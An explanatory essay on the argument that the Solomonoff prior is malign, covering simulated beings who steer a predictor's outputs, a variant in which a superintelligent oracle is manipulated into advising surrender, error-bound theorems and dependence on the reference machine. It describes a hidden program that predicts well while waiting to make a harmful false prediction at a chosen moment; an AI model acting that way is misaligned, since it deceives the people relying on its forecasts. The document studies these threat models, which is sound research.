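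The update gives the same advantage to programs without scheming inhabitants, such as the critic's rival program, which searches all possible worlds for important data and prints them. Christiano objects that such a program must include a description of the reference machine, written in that machine's own language. He thinks this takes far more code than a simple world whose inhabitants can work out the description. The critic replies that the inhabitants face the same overhead, and that a world capable of evolving life should be at least as capable of producing simple computations. They disagree about whether "the data behind important decisions" is shorter to describe directly or as something that evolved beings sometimes write down.

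### Can computable beings manipulate an uncomputable prior?

The beings in a world program are part of a computation, and M is uncomputable, so they cannot calculate M or fully simulate a universe in which somebody else does. Yet in step 5 they search other universes for people who use M.

A sceptic who raised this in 2024 saw only two possibilities. If the people in the other universe have the real M, no program can simulate that universe, so the beings cannot search it. They can influence M, but they don't understand its effects well enough to use it. If the universe is computable, its people have only an approximation of M. The beings could study and understand the approximation, but they may not be able to influence it, and the argument is supposed to be about M itself.

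There are two reasons to doubt that they could influence an approximation. People who want answers in their own lifetime would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates billions of years of galaxies before printing anything is very slow. It could be among the shortest programs that fit the data and still never get to run. (Priors that charge for time build this preference in.)

The other reason is that the beings can't learn what the user will do in time by simulating the user's universe. The user's approximation runs many programs, including the beings' own, so the beings' simulation contains a copy of their world. That copy runs more slowly than the original, because the computer also has to simulate the user's stars and planet and all the other programs. By the time the copy reaches the moment when the user reads its output, that moment is far in the beings' past and they can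 no longer change what they wrote. They could try to forecast the user's decisions without waiting for the simulation. They could easily guess that a readout spot will stay in use, but deciding what to write there could require forecasting another civilisation's history over an enormous length of time.

### Stopping before the question

An earlier estimate, from 2022, suggests a way around part of this. If the user's universe is computable apart from one device that gives M's exact predictions, the beings can simulate that universe up to the moment someone first uses the device, so they never have to simulate the device itself. In their own world, they then write out the data that person is about to enter, followed by the continuation they want.

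For later questions, the simulated minds need to know the device's earlier answers. If their program dominated the earlier prediction, they already know them. Otherwise, they can simulate what follows from each possible answer, which halves their weight for each bit of the answer. Other programs have the same difficulty, since the device's answers generally look like noise to all of them.

This reply seems good for the first use of such a device, but the anthropic update helps less as the devices become more common. If only one of a billion similar people in the universe has the device, the beings save about 30 bits because they don't have to specify which person they mean, but they save nothing if all billion have one. The estimate's author had expected steered programs to be unimportant, but came to believe that someone who used such a device for a rare, momentous decision couldn't trust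 it. The author still regards this as a curiosity, since nobody has such a device.

### Would a rough understanding be enough?

The sceptic's broader point is that it is hard for a candidate in a search to steer that search. Beings who understood the search well enough to predict its result could replace it. They need to know enough about M to manipulate it without knowing enough to compute it, and nobody had explained how that could be possible.

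One reply compares the beings to an expert who is one of ten advising a government. The expert can guess what makes the government trust an adviser, and can exploit the weaknesses of the other nine, without building a copy of the government. The other nine can do the same, so the experts are playing a game that some people are better at than others.

Another reply doesn't require a simulation. Suppose that a short program generated our universe, and that the universe had a centre we could reach by rocket. We could leave a plaque there, and anyone who ran the program and looked at the centre would read it. That is a convincing way to get a message out, but the argument also needs us to influence predictions. The plaque's text wouldn't match the data from anybody's camera, so a program that printed it would have no weight in a prediction about that camera.

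The user could perhaps approximate M well by running very many programs for very many steps each, even without knowing how much of M was still missing. But on any computer we could build, the runs would be far too short for a simulated civilisation to print anything, so steered programs would contribute nothing to the approximation. They would matter only to a user with enough computing power to run whole inhabited worlds from beginning to end.

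Defenders of the argument say that theorists normally study an ideal case because it is easier, and then correct for the differences. Computer scientists, for instance, analyse an algorithm's worst-case running time and learn from experience when real running times will be shorter. On this view, we can assume that competent beings would approximate M well even if we don't know how they would do it.

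### Approximations within approximations

The sceptic answered that leaving out a small effect usually causes a small error but can cause a large one, and gave an example from physics. Air has very little viscosity, but even a tiny amount creates a thin layer of slower air along the surface of a wing. A calculation that ignores viscosity leaves out this layer and gets the forces on the wing badly wrong.

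When the beings reason about the exact M, there is only one loop, because M contains those same beings. When they use a rough version of M, the loop becomes a series, because that version contains rough versions of the beings, who use an even rougher version, and so on. What happens at the top depends on every level below. The sceptic didn't claim to know whether the errors would die out or build up until the beings knew nothing useful about the user.

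Chess programs offer some reason for optimism. A program that considers its opponent's reply also has to consider its own reply to that, and it can't follow every line to the end of the game. Some programs treat both players as moving at random beyond a certain point and still play well, so the deeper levels can be crude without ruining the choice of the next move.

Christiano also helped develop a mathematical tool for this sort of self-reference, called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle, and it answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will print a 1, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Neither "yes" nor "no" can be right, but an oracle that gives each answer half the time is consistent.

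That could leave the beings with nothing to send, because if their message depends on what the oracle predicts about it, the only consistent prediction may be noise. A defender of the argument replied that this is a special case. If there are 2^100 possible messages and only two are consistent, learning that the message is one of those two provides 99 bits of information. The objector asked for a formal model, and nobody in the discussion had one. Without such a model, the claim that computable beings could manipulate people who use M rests largely on comparisons with chess players and government advisers.

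### Wyeth changes his mind

Wyeth used to think the argument failed for a different reason. He reasoned that if M gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then we should too. M would be responding correctly to the evidence, and nobody would be attacking it. He changed his mind in part after talking to other researchers at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University.

They persuaded Wyeth that M doesn't account for being run on a computer. We know that anyone who makes predictions about our universe is also part of it, so we expect the data to come from somewhere that has a predictor. M doesn't take this into account, so it needs bits to single out a robot's sensors from all the dust clouds and stars. The inhabitants of Adversaria, his name for the universe that runs the simulations, care only about decision makers and skip the rest. The argument then depends on whether Adversaria's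 laws take fewer bits than M needs to find the sensors. Wyeth doesn't know whether they do, but he no longer sees an obvious flaw in the logic.

He quotes an argument by Wei Dai that would make the simulations even harder to dismiss. Suppose both universes have the same laws, and simulators in Adversaria run a trillion copies of Predictoria, the universe with the predictor. Each copy should have about as much weight as the original. After the simulators intervene in one copy and see what follows, they can stop it and start again from a copy they haven't touched. The simulations would then keep their combined weight even as observers in the real Predictoria continue to see nothing unusual.

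A commenter doubts that a trillion copies would weigh a trillion times as much as one. This seems right, at least when the copies are equally easy to find. Picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which reduces the weight of each by a factor of a trillion and leaves the total roughly unchanged. Wyeth adds that the program must also specify when the simulators intervene. Few moments have short descriptions, and such moments become rarer as time goes on, so Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. It could still worry for many years before then, especially around important decisions.

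Several obstacles remain for Adversaria. Life has to evolve there fairly quickly, because specifying a very late moment may take a lot of code. Writing intelligence directly into the program would save time, but then a shorter program could use the same code to find the predictor in Predictoria and leave Adversaria out. The inhabitants also need a great deal of computing power and a strong interest in other universes. Predictoria has to be computable, and preferably simple, because Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include a complex universe.

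Some commenters on Wyeth's post think that if the simulators influence the people in Predictoria through threats or promises, a better theory of rational choice would solve the problem by leading those people to refuse to cooperate. The simulators would have no reason to run the simulations if they knew that their victims would ignore them. But an agent has to know what situation it is in before it can decide how to respond, and it relies on its prior to work that out. Nothing marks the manipulated predictions as manipulated, so the agent simply believes that most of its options lead to disaster.

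Wyeth compares the argument to one for intelligent design, which he shortens to "I think, therefore God exists." A reasoner who finds it surprising to be a thinking being instead of a rock might conclude that another thinking being arranged it. Similarly, M assigns a low prior probability to its data coming from a robot. Wyeth guesses that M probably isn't malign "in practice", and he is unsure whether the question has any practical importance. His post is the most recent of the ten in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong last revised in February 2026. The earliest is a sceptical post by X4vier from 2018.

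### The same trick without M

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument for malign predictions depends very little on M. He imagines that humanity has built an oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts what people will observe. An alien civilisation demands some of our territory. We ask the oracle whether our president will be satisfied in ten years if we go to war, and then ask the same question about giving in.

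By any normal calculation we would win the war, and the aliens' terms are terrible. But the oracle considers how little computation it would take to simulate an oracle facing this question, with nobody else in the simulation. There could be millions of such simulations for every real case, so it concludes that it is probably in one. It decides that the most likely reason to run them is to influence real oracles that reason in the same way, and that the most likely simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. They would show the oracle an unhappy president after a war and a happy one after a surrender. The oracle therefore honestly predicts that the president will be happier if we surrender, and we lose the territory as a result.

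According to Matolcsi, the main mistake was to ask for a probability, because we care about how likely each situation is multiplied by how much depends on it. Suppose there are a million simulations for each real crisis, but a billion times as much is at stake in the real crisis as in each simulation. The chance of being in the real crisis is about one in a million, yet the real crisis accounts for 99.9% of what is at stake. Someone who weighs the stakes should therefore act as if the crisis is real.

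This version avoids the objection from uncomputability. The simulators have to imitate an oracle that reasons about simulations, which is computable, and neither side needs M. But the oracle has to guess what unknown simulators want. A commenter on Wyeth's post argues that it can't, because a theory in which every possible simulator exists predicts everything, so we can't infer their values from it. Wyeth replies that if there is only one universe like Adversaria, Solomonoff induction will predict its values, and that if there are many, their values may still have something in common.

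M becomes relevant again if there are infinitely many universes. Simulated crises can't then outnumber real ones in any meaningful sense, because there are infinitely many of both. One solution is to give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and to do the same for moments within each universe. As Matolcsi understands it, the Solomonoff prior predicts with these weights. He finds the weights for universes intuitive and the weights for moments "very wacky". A friend of his who accepts both once said that humanity had greatly benefited its souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, because everyone who lived near it became easier to describe. With these weights, the simulators no longer need to run millions of copies, because a single simulation is enough if it takes place in a simple universe, at a spot with a short description.

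## How many wrong predictions can such programs cause, and when?

Suppose the inhabitants of a simulated world have the motive and the means, and their steered program holds most of the weight in M. They can still cause only a limited number of wrong predictions, provided the data come from a computable source. The limit is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program for that source. But the theorem behind this limit gives almost no information about when the errors will occur.

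### The guarantee and its proof

The proof uses log loss to score predictions. If a forecaster gave probability q to what then happened, the loss is −log₂ q bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 10 bits for 1/1,024, and zero for certainty about the right answer.

Take a source that involves no chance, such as a 1,000-bit program that prints the data forever.

1. This program is one of those that M adds up. However long the data x become, M(x) is therefore at least 2^(−1000).
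2. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that M gave to each bit of x, given the bits before it.
3. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so M's total log loss on x is −log M(x). By step 1, this is at most 1,000 bits.

If the source involves chance, nobody can avoid some loss, so the theorem compares M with a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Write μ(x) for the probability that the source produces x. Levin's theorem then takes the form

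M(x) ≥ w · μ(x), for every x

where w is about 2^(−K(μ)), and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. This is the dominance inequality. M's total loss minus the informed forecaster's is log(μ(x)/M(x)), which is at most −log w, or about K(μ) bits. It doesn't matter how long the data are.

Sterkenburg points out that this difference stays below the limit on every individual sequence, wherever the data come from. The proof still works if any computable forecaster replaces the true source, so M never does worse than that forecaster by more than about the length of the forecaster's program.

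For the 1,000-bit source without chance, the limit translates into these numbers of errors:

| Probability that M gave to the wrong bit | Loss each time | Most times this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| 90% | 3.3 bits | 301 |
| 99.9% | 10 bits | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 20 bits | 50 |

No other method could do much better overall. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, notes that for most sources a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. A forecaster has to learn from the data which program is generating it, and there are about 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits.

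### What "expected" means, and what the theorem assumes

Textbooks usually state the limit for the *expected* excess loss, which is the average over all the sequences the source could produce, weighted by their probability. The average is useful because, on a single sequence, M might beat the informed forecaster on some bits by chance, and those gains could offset serious errors on others. On average, no forecaster does better on any bit than one who knows the true probabilities, so the expected excess loss on each bit is never negative. Since the total is finite, the expected excess loss per bit must shrink towards zero.

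Even if the average error is small, the error can occasionally be large. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives this as the reason for using expectations, since an unlikely run of data can throw the predictions off much further than usual. Hutter cites a result showing that such runs are rare. It concerns a related measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance, whose expected total also has a limit. The chance that the total exceeds this limit by 20 is at most about 1 in 22,000. When the source involves no chance, it can produce only one sequence, so the limit holds with certainty.

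The main assumption is that the source is computable. Game theorists call the general condition, that the forecaster's hypotheses include the true one, a "grain of truth". Suppose instead that someone who can consult M always writes down the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. M's loss is then at least 1 bit on every prediction, forever. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no program could do what this person does.

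Such a contrarian is far-fetched, but a milder version of the problem arises when anyone acts on M's predictions and feeds the results back to M. The source of the data then includes M, so it may no longer be computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict one another and describes securing a grain of truth as a central difficulty. It uses reflective oracles to do so, so its guarantee does not apply to M itself.

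### Twenty bits to spend

In an invented example, only two programs still fit the data. The honest one, which is the true source, is 1,000 bits long, and the steered one is 980. Because the steered program is 20 bits shorter, it has 2^20 times the weight, so the odds are about a million to one in its favour.

As long as the two programs agree, M predicts correctly, whichever has the weight. Then the inhabitants print a false bit. M gave that bit a probability of more than 99.9999%, and the true bit less than one in a million. The error adds 20 bits to M's loss and eliminates the steered program, leaving the honest one with all the weight.

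So a deterministic steered program can cause one error. The theorem limits M's total loss to 1,000 bits. M's weight for the past data was about 2^(−980), so it had already lost about 980 bits in eliminating all the other programs, which leaves about 20 bits for any further loss.

A steered program that uses random bits can make the 20 bits last longer, because it can give the true bit a low probability instead of none. The honest program then catches up after about this many predictions:

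| Probability that the steered program gives the true bit | Cost to it each time | Predictions until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | all its weight | eliminated by the first |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 3 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 20 |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 131 |

No matter how the inhabitants mix these, M can make at most 20 more errors in which it gives the wrong bit a probability of 50% or more. Each such error at least doubles the honest program's share of the weight, which starts at about one in a million and is close to 100% after 20 doublings. Several steered programs working together would face the same limit if their combined weight were a million times that of the honest program.

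A steered program loses much less from small distortions when the outcome itself is uncertain. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50% and the steered program says 60%. The event happens half the time, and when it does, the steered program gains on the honest one. On average it loses only about 0.03 bits per prediction, so it could do this some 680 times before the odds between the two programs were even. It could also report a 1-in-1,000 risk as one in a million for about 2,300 predictions, at an average loss of less than 0.01 bits each. Log loss penalizes that error only slightly, but the error might matter to someone deciding whether to build a reactor.

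The steered program's lead could be much larger than 20 bits, and each extra bit allows roughly one more serious error. Hutter reports a theorem that limits the lead in some cases. After n bits of data, the expected future error is at most proportional to

K(μ given the data) + K(n)

up to a constant. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the source to someone who already has the data. For a source without chance, the reason is easy to see. Take any steered program that has been right so far, and add code that stops it after n bits, works out the true source from those bits, and continues honestly. The new program is longer than the steered one only by the added code. If the true source is easy to read off from the data, the honest side therefore can't be far behind.

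Hutter's example is a source that shows the same complicated picture over and over. If the picture takes a million bits to describe, the original theorem allows about a million errors, while the newer one allows only a handful after the first picture. For less obvious sources, the first term may be large, and then the inhabitants keep a large advantage.

### When the errors come

The simplest case is a sequence of zeros that might at some point turn into ones. How much probability does M give to a 1 after n zeros? Hutter proves the result with the symbols the other way round, for a zero after n ones, but swapping them changes only the constant:

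M(1 | n zeros) = 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor

Half of the proof puts the same piece of code in front of every program that prints n zeros. This code contains n, runs the program until it has printed n zeros, and then prints a 1. It adds about K(n) bits, so the new programs together have about 2^(−K(n)) times the weight of the old ones. The same method works for any data, since every program that fits has a slightly longer version that prints the same first n bits and then the opposite of the original's next bit.

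The other half shows that M can't assign the switch much more than this. The strings 1, 01, 001, ... are incompatible with one another, so their weights in M add up to at most 1. Only a few of them can have a large weight, and a version of the coding theorem shows that these are the ones where n has a short description. M's weight for n zeros never falls below a fixed positive amount, because a short program prints zeros forever.

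The probability of a switch therefore depends on how easy n is to describe. For comparison, under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the probability of a change after n identical observations is 1/(n + 2). He applied it to the sun, which he believed had risen 1,826,213 times since the creation. The figures for M below ignore the constant factor, and the 10 bits for 2^20 are a guess.

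| Number of zeros so far | Bits to describe it | M's probability of a 1 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 739,284 | at least 20 | at most 1 in a million | 1 in 739,286 |
| 2^20 = 1,048,576 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,048,578 |
| BB(6) | 58 | 1 in 3 × 10^17 | too small to write out |

Suppose the switch comes at n = B(k), the longest running time of any halting program of at most k bits. A program of about k bits can run the longest-running of these programs, print a zero for each step it takes, and then print ones forever. If this program is the true source, M predicts zeros with growing confidence for B(k) bits, and then the next bit is a 1, to which M had assigned a probability of about 2^(−k). The loss on that single prediction is about k bits, nearly all that the theorem allows for a source of that length.

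No program can take the length of a source and return a date after which M will make no more large errors. B(k) eventually outgrows every computable function of k, so any program's answer would be too early for some source.

The same holds for the honest program and the steered one. A program of about 2,000 bits could contain both, run them side by side and halt when they first disagree. If they haven't disagreed within B(2,000) steps, they never will. This limit is too large to be useful, because a steered world with a six-state machine as its clock could match the honest one for more than 2↑↑2↑↑2↑↑9 steps.

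This also weakens Wyeth's argument that Predictoria can eventually stop worrying about interference because moments with short descriptions become rare. At most about a million moments have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so M can give an interruption a probability above one in a million only about a million times, up to the constant. But the last of these moments comes at around B(20), and in general the last moment with a description of k bits or fewer comes at around B(k).

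Hutter does give a limit, which he calls weak, on the error at a particular position. The probability that M gives to a wrong bit at position n is at most 2^(2L − K(n)), up to a constant factor, where L is the length of the shortest program that prints the data so far and K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. If L is 1,000 bits, the limit is uninformative until K(n) exceeds 2,000 bits. That would require roughly 10^600 bits of data, and even then the limit would be uninformative at every position with a short description. For any data a person could collect from a source this complex, the theorem doesn't rule out a serious error on the next bit.

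### Is it reasonable to expect trouble on round dates?

Some critics consider these late switches a defect of M even if nobody is steering anything. In an older online discussion, one complained that a few bits of code are enough to add a long-running busy beaver that changes the output when it halts. Anyone who relied on M would always assign probabilities above 1 in 1,024 to various arbitrary future doomsdays, because each takes less than 10 bits of extra code. The critic argued that a sensible forecaster would start with a smooth curve for the probability of doomsday over time and add sharp peaks only after a great deal of evidence, whereas M has such peaks from the start, at dates that depend on the details of a Turing machine.

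The figure of 10 bits depends on the reference machine, and at most 1,024 dates could have descriptions that short. Hutter also shows that the sum of M's probabilities of a switch over all n is finite. Under Laplace's smooth rule, the sum is infinite.

Hutter concedes that the peaks look odd but doesn't find them completely absurd. He points out that programmers expected serious software failures on 1 January 2000 because of the date's digits, and that the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. He adds that we often don't know when a sequence began. Nobody knows exactly how many times the sun has risen, for example, and averaging over the possible counts would smooth out the peaks.

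That last reply doesn't help someone who feeds a file into M. The count then starts at the first bit of the file, so the peaks fall where the file's length has a short description. The starting point of the recording is usually an accident, unrelated to the world the file describes. The critic seems to be right that these peaks are artefacts, although most are very small.

### Does a limit on the total protect anyone?

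Two commenters argued about this under Wyeth's post, *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. One defended a version of the method that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, for which a similar theorem holds. The other asked how anyone could know that the winning program had no goals of its own. The defender replied that the limits on prediction error resolve that concern.

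The sceptic answered that the limits were "asymptotic or average-case" and so useless for this purpose. A program with goals also predicts very well on average, so it stays well within the limits and can wait as long as it needs to for the right moment to make a false prediction. The sceptic offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the limits could rule this out. The defender pointed out that the limits cover the total expected error over all the data. The sceptic already knew that, and repeated that a program could choose when to make its errors.

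The defender is right that the theorem holds after any number of bits and, for a source without chance, doesn't just hold on average. But the sceptic is right that it still allows a harmful mistake. In the example with a 20-bit lead, the theorem guarantees that the inhabitants can make M assign near certainty to a false prediction at most once. If that prediction leads engineers to build the wrong machine, M's later accuracy is little comfort to them.

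Wyeth had a similar exchange with another commenter. He argued that experience should correct a prior that is wrong about which universe we are in, because learning starts as soon as the simulation hypothesis and the ordinary one make different predictions. The commenter replied that by then it may be too late, if the simulators have promised a reward for an irreversible act, such as handing over all power. Wyeth had noted that threats may stay credible for longer than promises. People can see that a promise was false when the reward doesn't arrive, but if they give in to a threat, they never find out whether it was real.

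The theorem has the same gap, because it counts errors only on bits that arrive. Suppose engineers ask M what would happen under each of two plans, and M falsely predicts disaster for the better one. They choose the other plan, no data come in about the rejected one, and the steered program loses no weight. The sceptic mentions this possibility only in passing, but it may be the more serious problem, because the inhabitants could do this repeatedly without using up any of their 20 bits.

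Hutter also proves a limit on the losses of someone who makes decisions with M. If a person who knew a 1,000-bit source would lose nothing, the user of M loses at most about 1,390 units in total, where one unit is the largest possible loss from a single decision. If most decisions are about whether to carry an umbrella but one is about the survival of a civilisation, a unit has to be as large as the loss of the civilisation, and the limit allows more than a thousand losses of that size.

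A theorem that answered the sceptic would have to limit the chance of a particular bad event. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* gives such a theorem for a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. By design, the imitator underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take, and with the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator what to do instead of acting. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, the theorem limits how likely it can be with the imitator in charge, even at the beginning, when the imitator has learned nothing. The requests for help quickly become rarer. The result assumes that the imitator's hypotheses include the true demonstrator, and it requires a person who is available to answer and whose own behaviour is safe.

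## How much depends on the choice of programming language?

The limit on M's errors, Xu's 16 bytes for an inhabited world and the critic's 96 bits for a steered program are all program lengths. They depend on the reference machine, which can be any of infinitely many universal machines. The usual defence is that the choice makes little difference, because a program written for one machine needs only a fixed amount of extra code to run on another.

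### The invariance theorem

Mathematicians call this result the invariance theorem. Let U and V be any two universal machines, and write K_U(x) and K_V(x) for the complexity of a string x on each of them. Then there is a number c, the same for every x, such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof takes three steps.

1. U is universal, so it can imitate V. Some fixed piece of code, an interpreter, makes U treat the rest of its input as a program for V. Let c be the interpreter's length in bits.
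2. Take the shortest program that prints x on V. It has K_V(x) bits.
3. Put the interpreter in front of it. The result has K_V(x) + c bits and prints x on U, so the shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that.

The same argument with the machines swapped gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + d, where d is the length of an interpreter for U that runs on V. The argument also applies to M. Every program that contributes to M(x) on V has a counterpart on U that is c bits longer, so M(x) on U is at least 2^(−c) times its value on V.

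The interpreters stay the same size however long the data are. If each takes 300 bits, two machines' measurements of a complexity of a billion bits can differ by at most 0.00003%. However, Sterkenburg points out that the order of the choices matters. The difference per bit of data shrinks to nothing if we fix two machines and then let the data grow. But when the data are fixed first, as they are for someone who wants a prediction from the data at hand, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like.

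### What 300 bits can do

Changing a program's length by 300 bits changes its weight by a factor of 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Xu estimates the smallest inhabited world at 128 bits in total, and Christiano's critic put the gap between the steered program and its rival at 66 bits. A 300-bit interpreter could therefore outweigh both figures.

Changing the machine can't reverse a large enough difference in program length. Suppose one hypothesis's shortest program on U is g bits shorter than another's. Moving to V can lengthen the first by at most d bits and shorten the second by at most c bits, so if g is greater than c + d, the first is still shorter on V.

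If the interpreters take 300 bits each way, changing machines cannot reverse a gap of more than 600 bits between two programs. In the invented figures for a million bits of typing, the program that stores the text took 200,000 bits and the program for our universe took 4,200, so the universe program would be shorter on both machines. But the program for the other universe, which simulates ours, took 3,700 bits. It is only 500 bits shorter than the program for our universe, so changing machines could reverse their order.

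### Building a machine to order

The constant can be far larger than 300 bits. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller considers a string s of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary universal machine. He then defines a second machine. If its input is 0, it prints s and halts. If its input starts with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, because it can run any ordinary program with one extra bit added at the front. But the probability of s is more than 1/2 on this machine, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary one.

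The same trick works for a world program. The first machine below, the world-first machine, runs the program for the other universe if its input starts with 0. If the input starts with 1, it runs the rest of the input as an ordinary program.

We can make the world program long by building a text-first machine. If its input starts with 0, it prints the million bits of typing built into it, then zeros forever. If its input starts with a thousand ones, it runs the rest of the input as an ordinary program. On any other input it prints nothing.

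| Reference machine | Stored text | Our universe | Other universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200,000 | 4,200 | 3,700 |
| World-first | 200,001 | 4,201 | 1 |
| Text-first | 1 | 5,200 | 4,700 |

All three machines are universal, and the invariance theorem holds for each pair of them. The shortest program that fits the typing simulates a world full of minds on the first two machines, but on the third it is a list followed by zeros. So whether the shortest predictor is a simulated mind depends on the machine, and the claim is neither true nor false until the machine is specified.

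Of the two rigged machines, the world-first one can do more damage. The text-first machine gives almost all the probability to the typist producing only zeros from now on, but the first 1 permanently rules out the program that predicts this. After that, the two universes have the same ratio of weights as on the ordinary machine. On the world-first machine, the inhabitants of the other universe have a lead of 4,200 bits over ours, which is enough for them to cause roughly 4,200 serious errors at times they choose.

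Machines less obviously contrived than these two can also give odd results. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the example of a string of ten zeros. In an ordinary language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a "gruesome" language with different basic instructions, the second program is shorter, and the forecaster expects a 1. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined an emerald as "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and which word counts as simpler depends only on which one the language treats as basic.

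Defenders answer that forecasters with different machines come to agree as data accumulate. They do so with probability 1 if the data come from a computable source, but the result sets no date by which they will agree. A steered program needs only one important prediction to go wrong before then. Neth also argues that the defenders' answer fails for the approximations a computer could run.

### Why agents fare worse than forecasters

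*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines what happens when an agent uses such a prior to choose actions as well as to predict. It studies AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which puts a universal prior on all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For prediction, changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of errors. Leike and Hutter construct two priors to prove that AIXI has no such guarantee.

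The first is called the indifference prior. Suppose the agent makes 100 decisions in its lifetime, each between left and right. The rigged machine reads the first 100 bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each decision. If the bit is 1, the machine swaps left and right before passing the agent's choice to the environment. All keys are equally long, so they have equal weight, and whatever the agent does, the environment receives what amounts to 100 coin tosses. Past decisions reveal nothing about the rest of the key. The agent therefore expects the same reward from every course of action, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

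Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of 100 bits or fewer, and a longer-lived agent would need a different machine. The second construction, the dogmatic prior, is harder to dismiss. It goes as follows:

1. Choose any computable policy, such as "do nothing".
2. Define an environment that behaves exactly as the agent's original prior would predict for as long as the agent follows the policy. At the first deviation, the reward drops to zero forever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
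3. Give this environment a weight of 1/2, and scale the original prior down to a small weight, such as 1/200.

While the agent obeys, the two parts of the prior make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. The agent stays about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. On a scale where the best possible total reward is 1, disobeying has an expected value of less than 0.01. If the agent expects a reward of 0.3 from doing nothing, it does nothing. It disobeys only if it expects almost no reward from obeying.

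An agent with a dogmatic prior can do worse than guessing. Leike and Hutter imagine a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. An agent with a dogmatic prior built around this policy follows it and averages 1/3 per bit, while coin tosses would average 1/2. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem, because the threat of future punishment doesn't affect its choices.

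In pure prediction, a forecaster sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so a false hypothesis eventually loses its weight. An agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, so AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy but may never learn about the alternatives. The engineers who ask M about two plans and carry out only one are in the same position, even though M itself only makes predictions.

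Extra exploration would help. Leike and Hutter cite an agent called BayesExp, which explores often enough that its average performance approaches the best possible, whichever machine defines its prior. But it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, so this is a poor remedy for a bad prior in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

### Can anyone single out a natural machine?

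The rigged machines look artificial, so perhaps a rule could exclude them. One idea is to use the smallest universal machine. Calude (2009), in *Simplicity via Provability for Universal Prefix-free Turing Machines*, lists several candidates. Written out plainly, their tables take up very little space:

| Discoverer | States | Symbols | Approximate size of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | 7 | 4 | 168 bits |
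| Neary and Woods | 5 | 5 | 148 bits |
| Rogozhin | 4 | 6 | 142 bits |

A small table limits how far anyone can rig the machine. Suppose that Rogozhin's machine had a one-bit program for the other universe. The ordinary machine could then run that universe with the 142-bit table, the one-bit program and some general code for following tables. Unless that general code were longer than 3,500 bits, the total would be less than the supposed minimum of 3,700 bits.

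But the rule doesn't pick out one machine. Rogozhin's has the fewest states of the three, and Minsky's has the fewest symbols. Even smaller machines are universal in a weaker sense, and researchers have disputed what should count. There is also a choice of how to encode programs on the tape. Calude describes a standard way to build a universal machine from a list of all machines, in which a program selects the machine at place i by starting with i zeros and a one. The interpreter for that machine therefore takes i + 1 bits. The theory doesn't prescribe an order for the list, and moving a machine from place 3,000 to place 3 shortens its interpreter by 2,997 bits.

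Another idea is to accept only machines that have short interpreters for one another. This rule would separate the world-first machine from the ordinary one, because an interpreter for it on the ordinary machine must contain the whole world program. But the rule might not exclude a dogmatic machine. By Leike and Hutter's count, such a machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs in the example above. An interpreter for the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one mostly describes the ordinary machine and the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. Leike and Hutter also observe that the rule needs a machine to start from, so someone still has to choose one.

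Müller tried to avoid choosing a starting machine. He considered a random walk among universal machines in which the current machine is fed random bits. After each bit, it treats the remaining input as some machine would, perhaps a different one, and the walk moves to that machine, skipping any that are not universal. In the long run, the walk should spend most of its time at machines that are easy to imitate. His rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with one bit, while it takes about a million bits for the ordinary one to imitate the rigged one. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, those shares could serve as natural weights for averaging over all machines, which would give each string a probability that did not depend on any single machine.

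Müller proved that the shares don't settle down. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines, each a slightly altered copy of the one before, and compared it to a computer virus. The first machine passes control to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. These probabilities multiply to about 0.289, so a walk that enters the chain at the first machine has at least about a 29% chance of never coming back.

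The method does work for some restricted sets of machines. In Müller's example, a particular string of input bits makes every machine in the set reset to the same universal machine, but both the string and the machine are arbitrary choices. Müller also shows that no such set can be the unique natural one. Applying any reversible, computable renaming of strings to the output of every machine in the set produces a new set that works just as well but moves the probability of one string to another.

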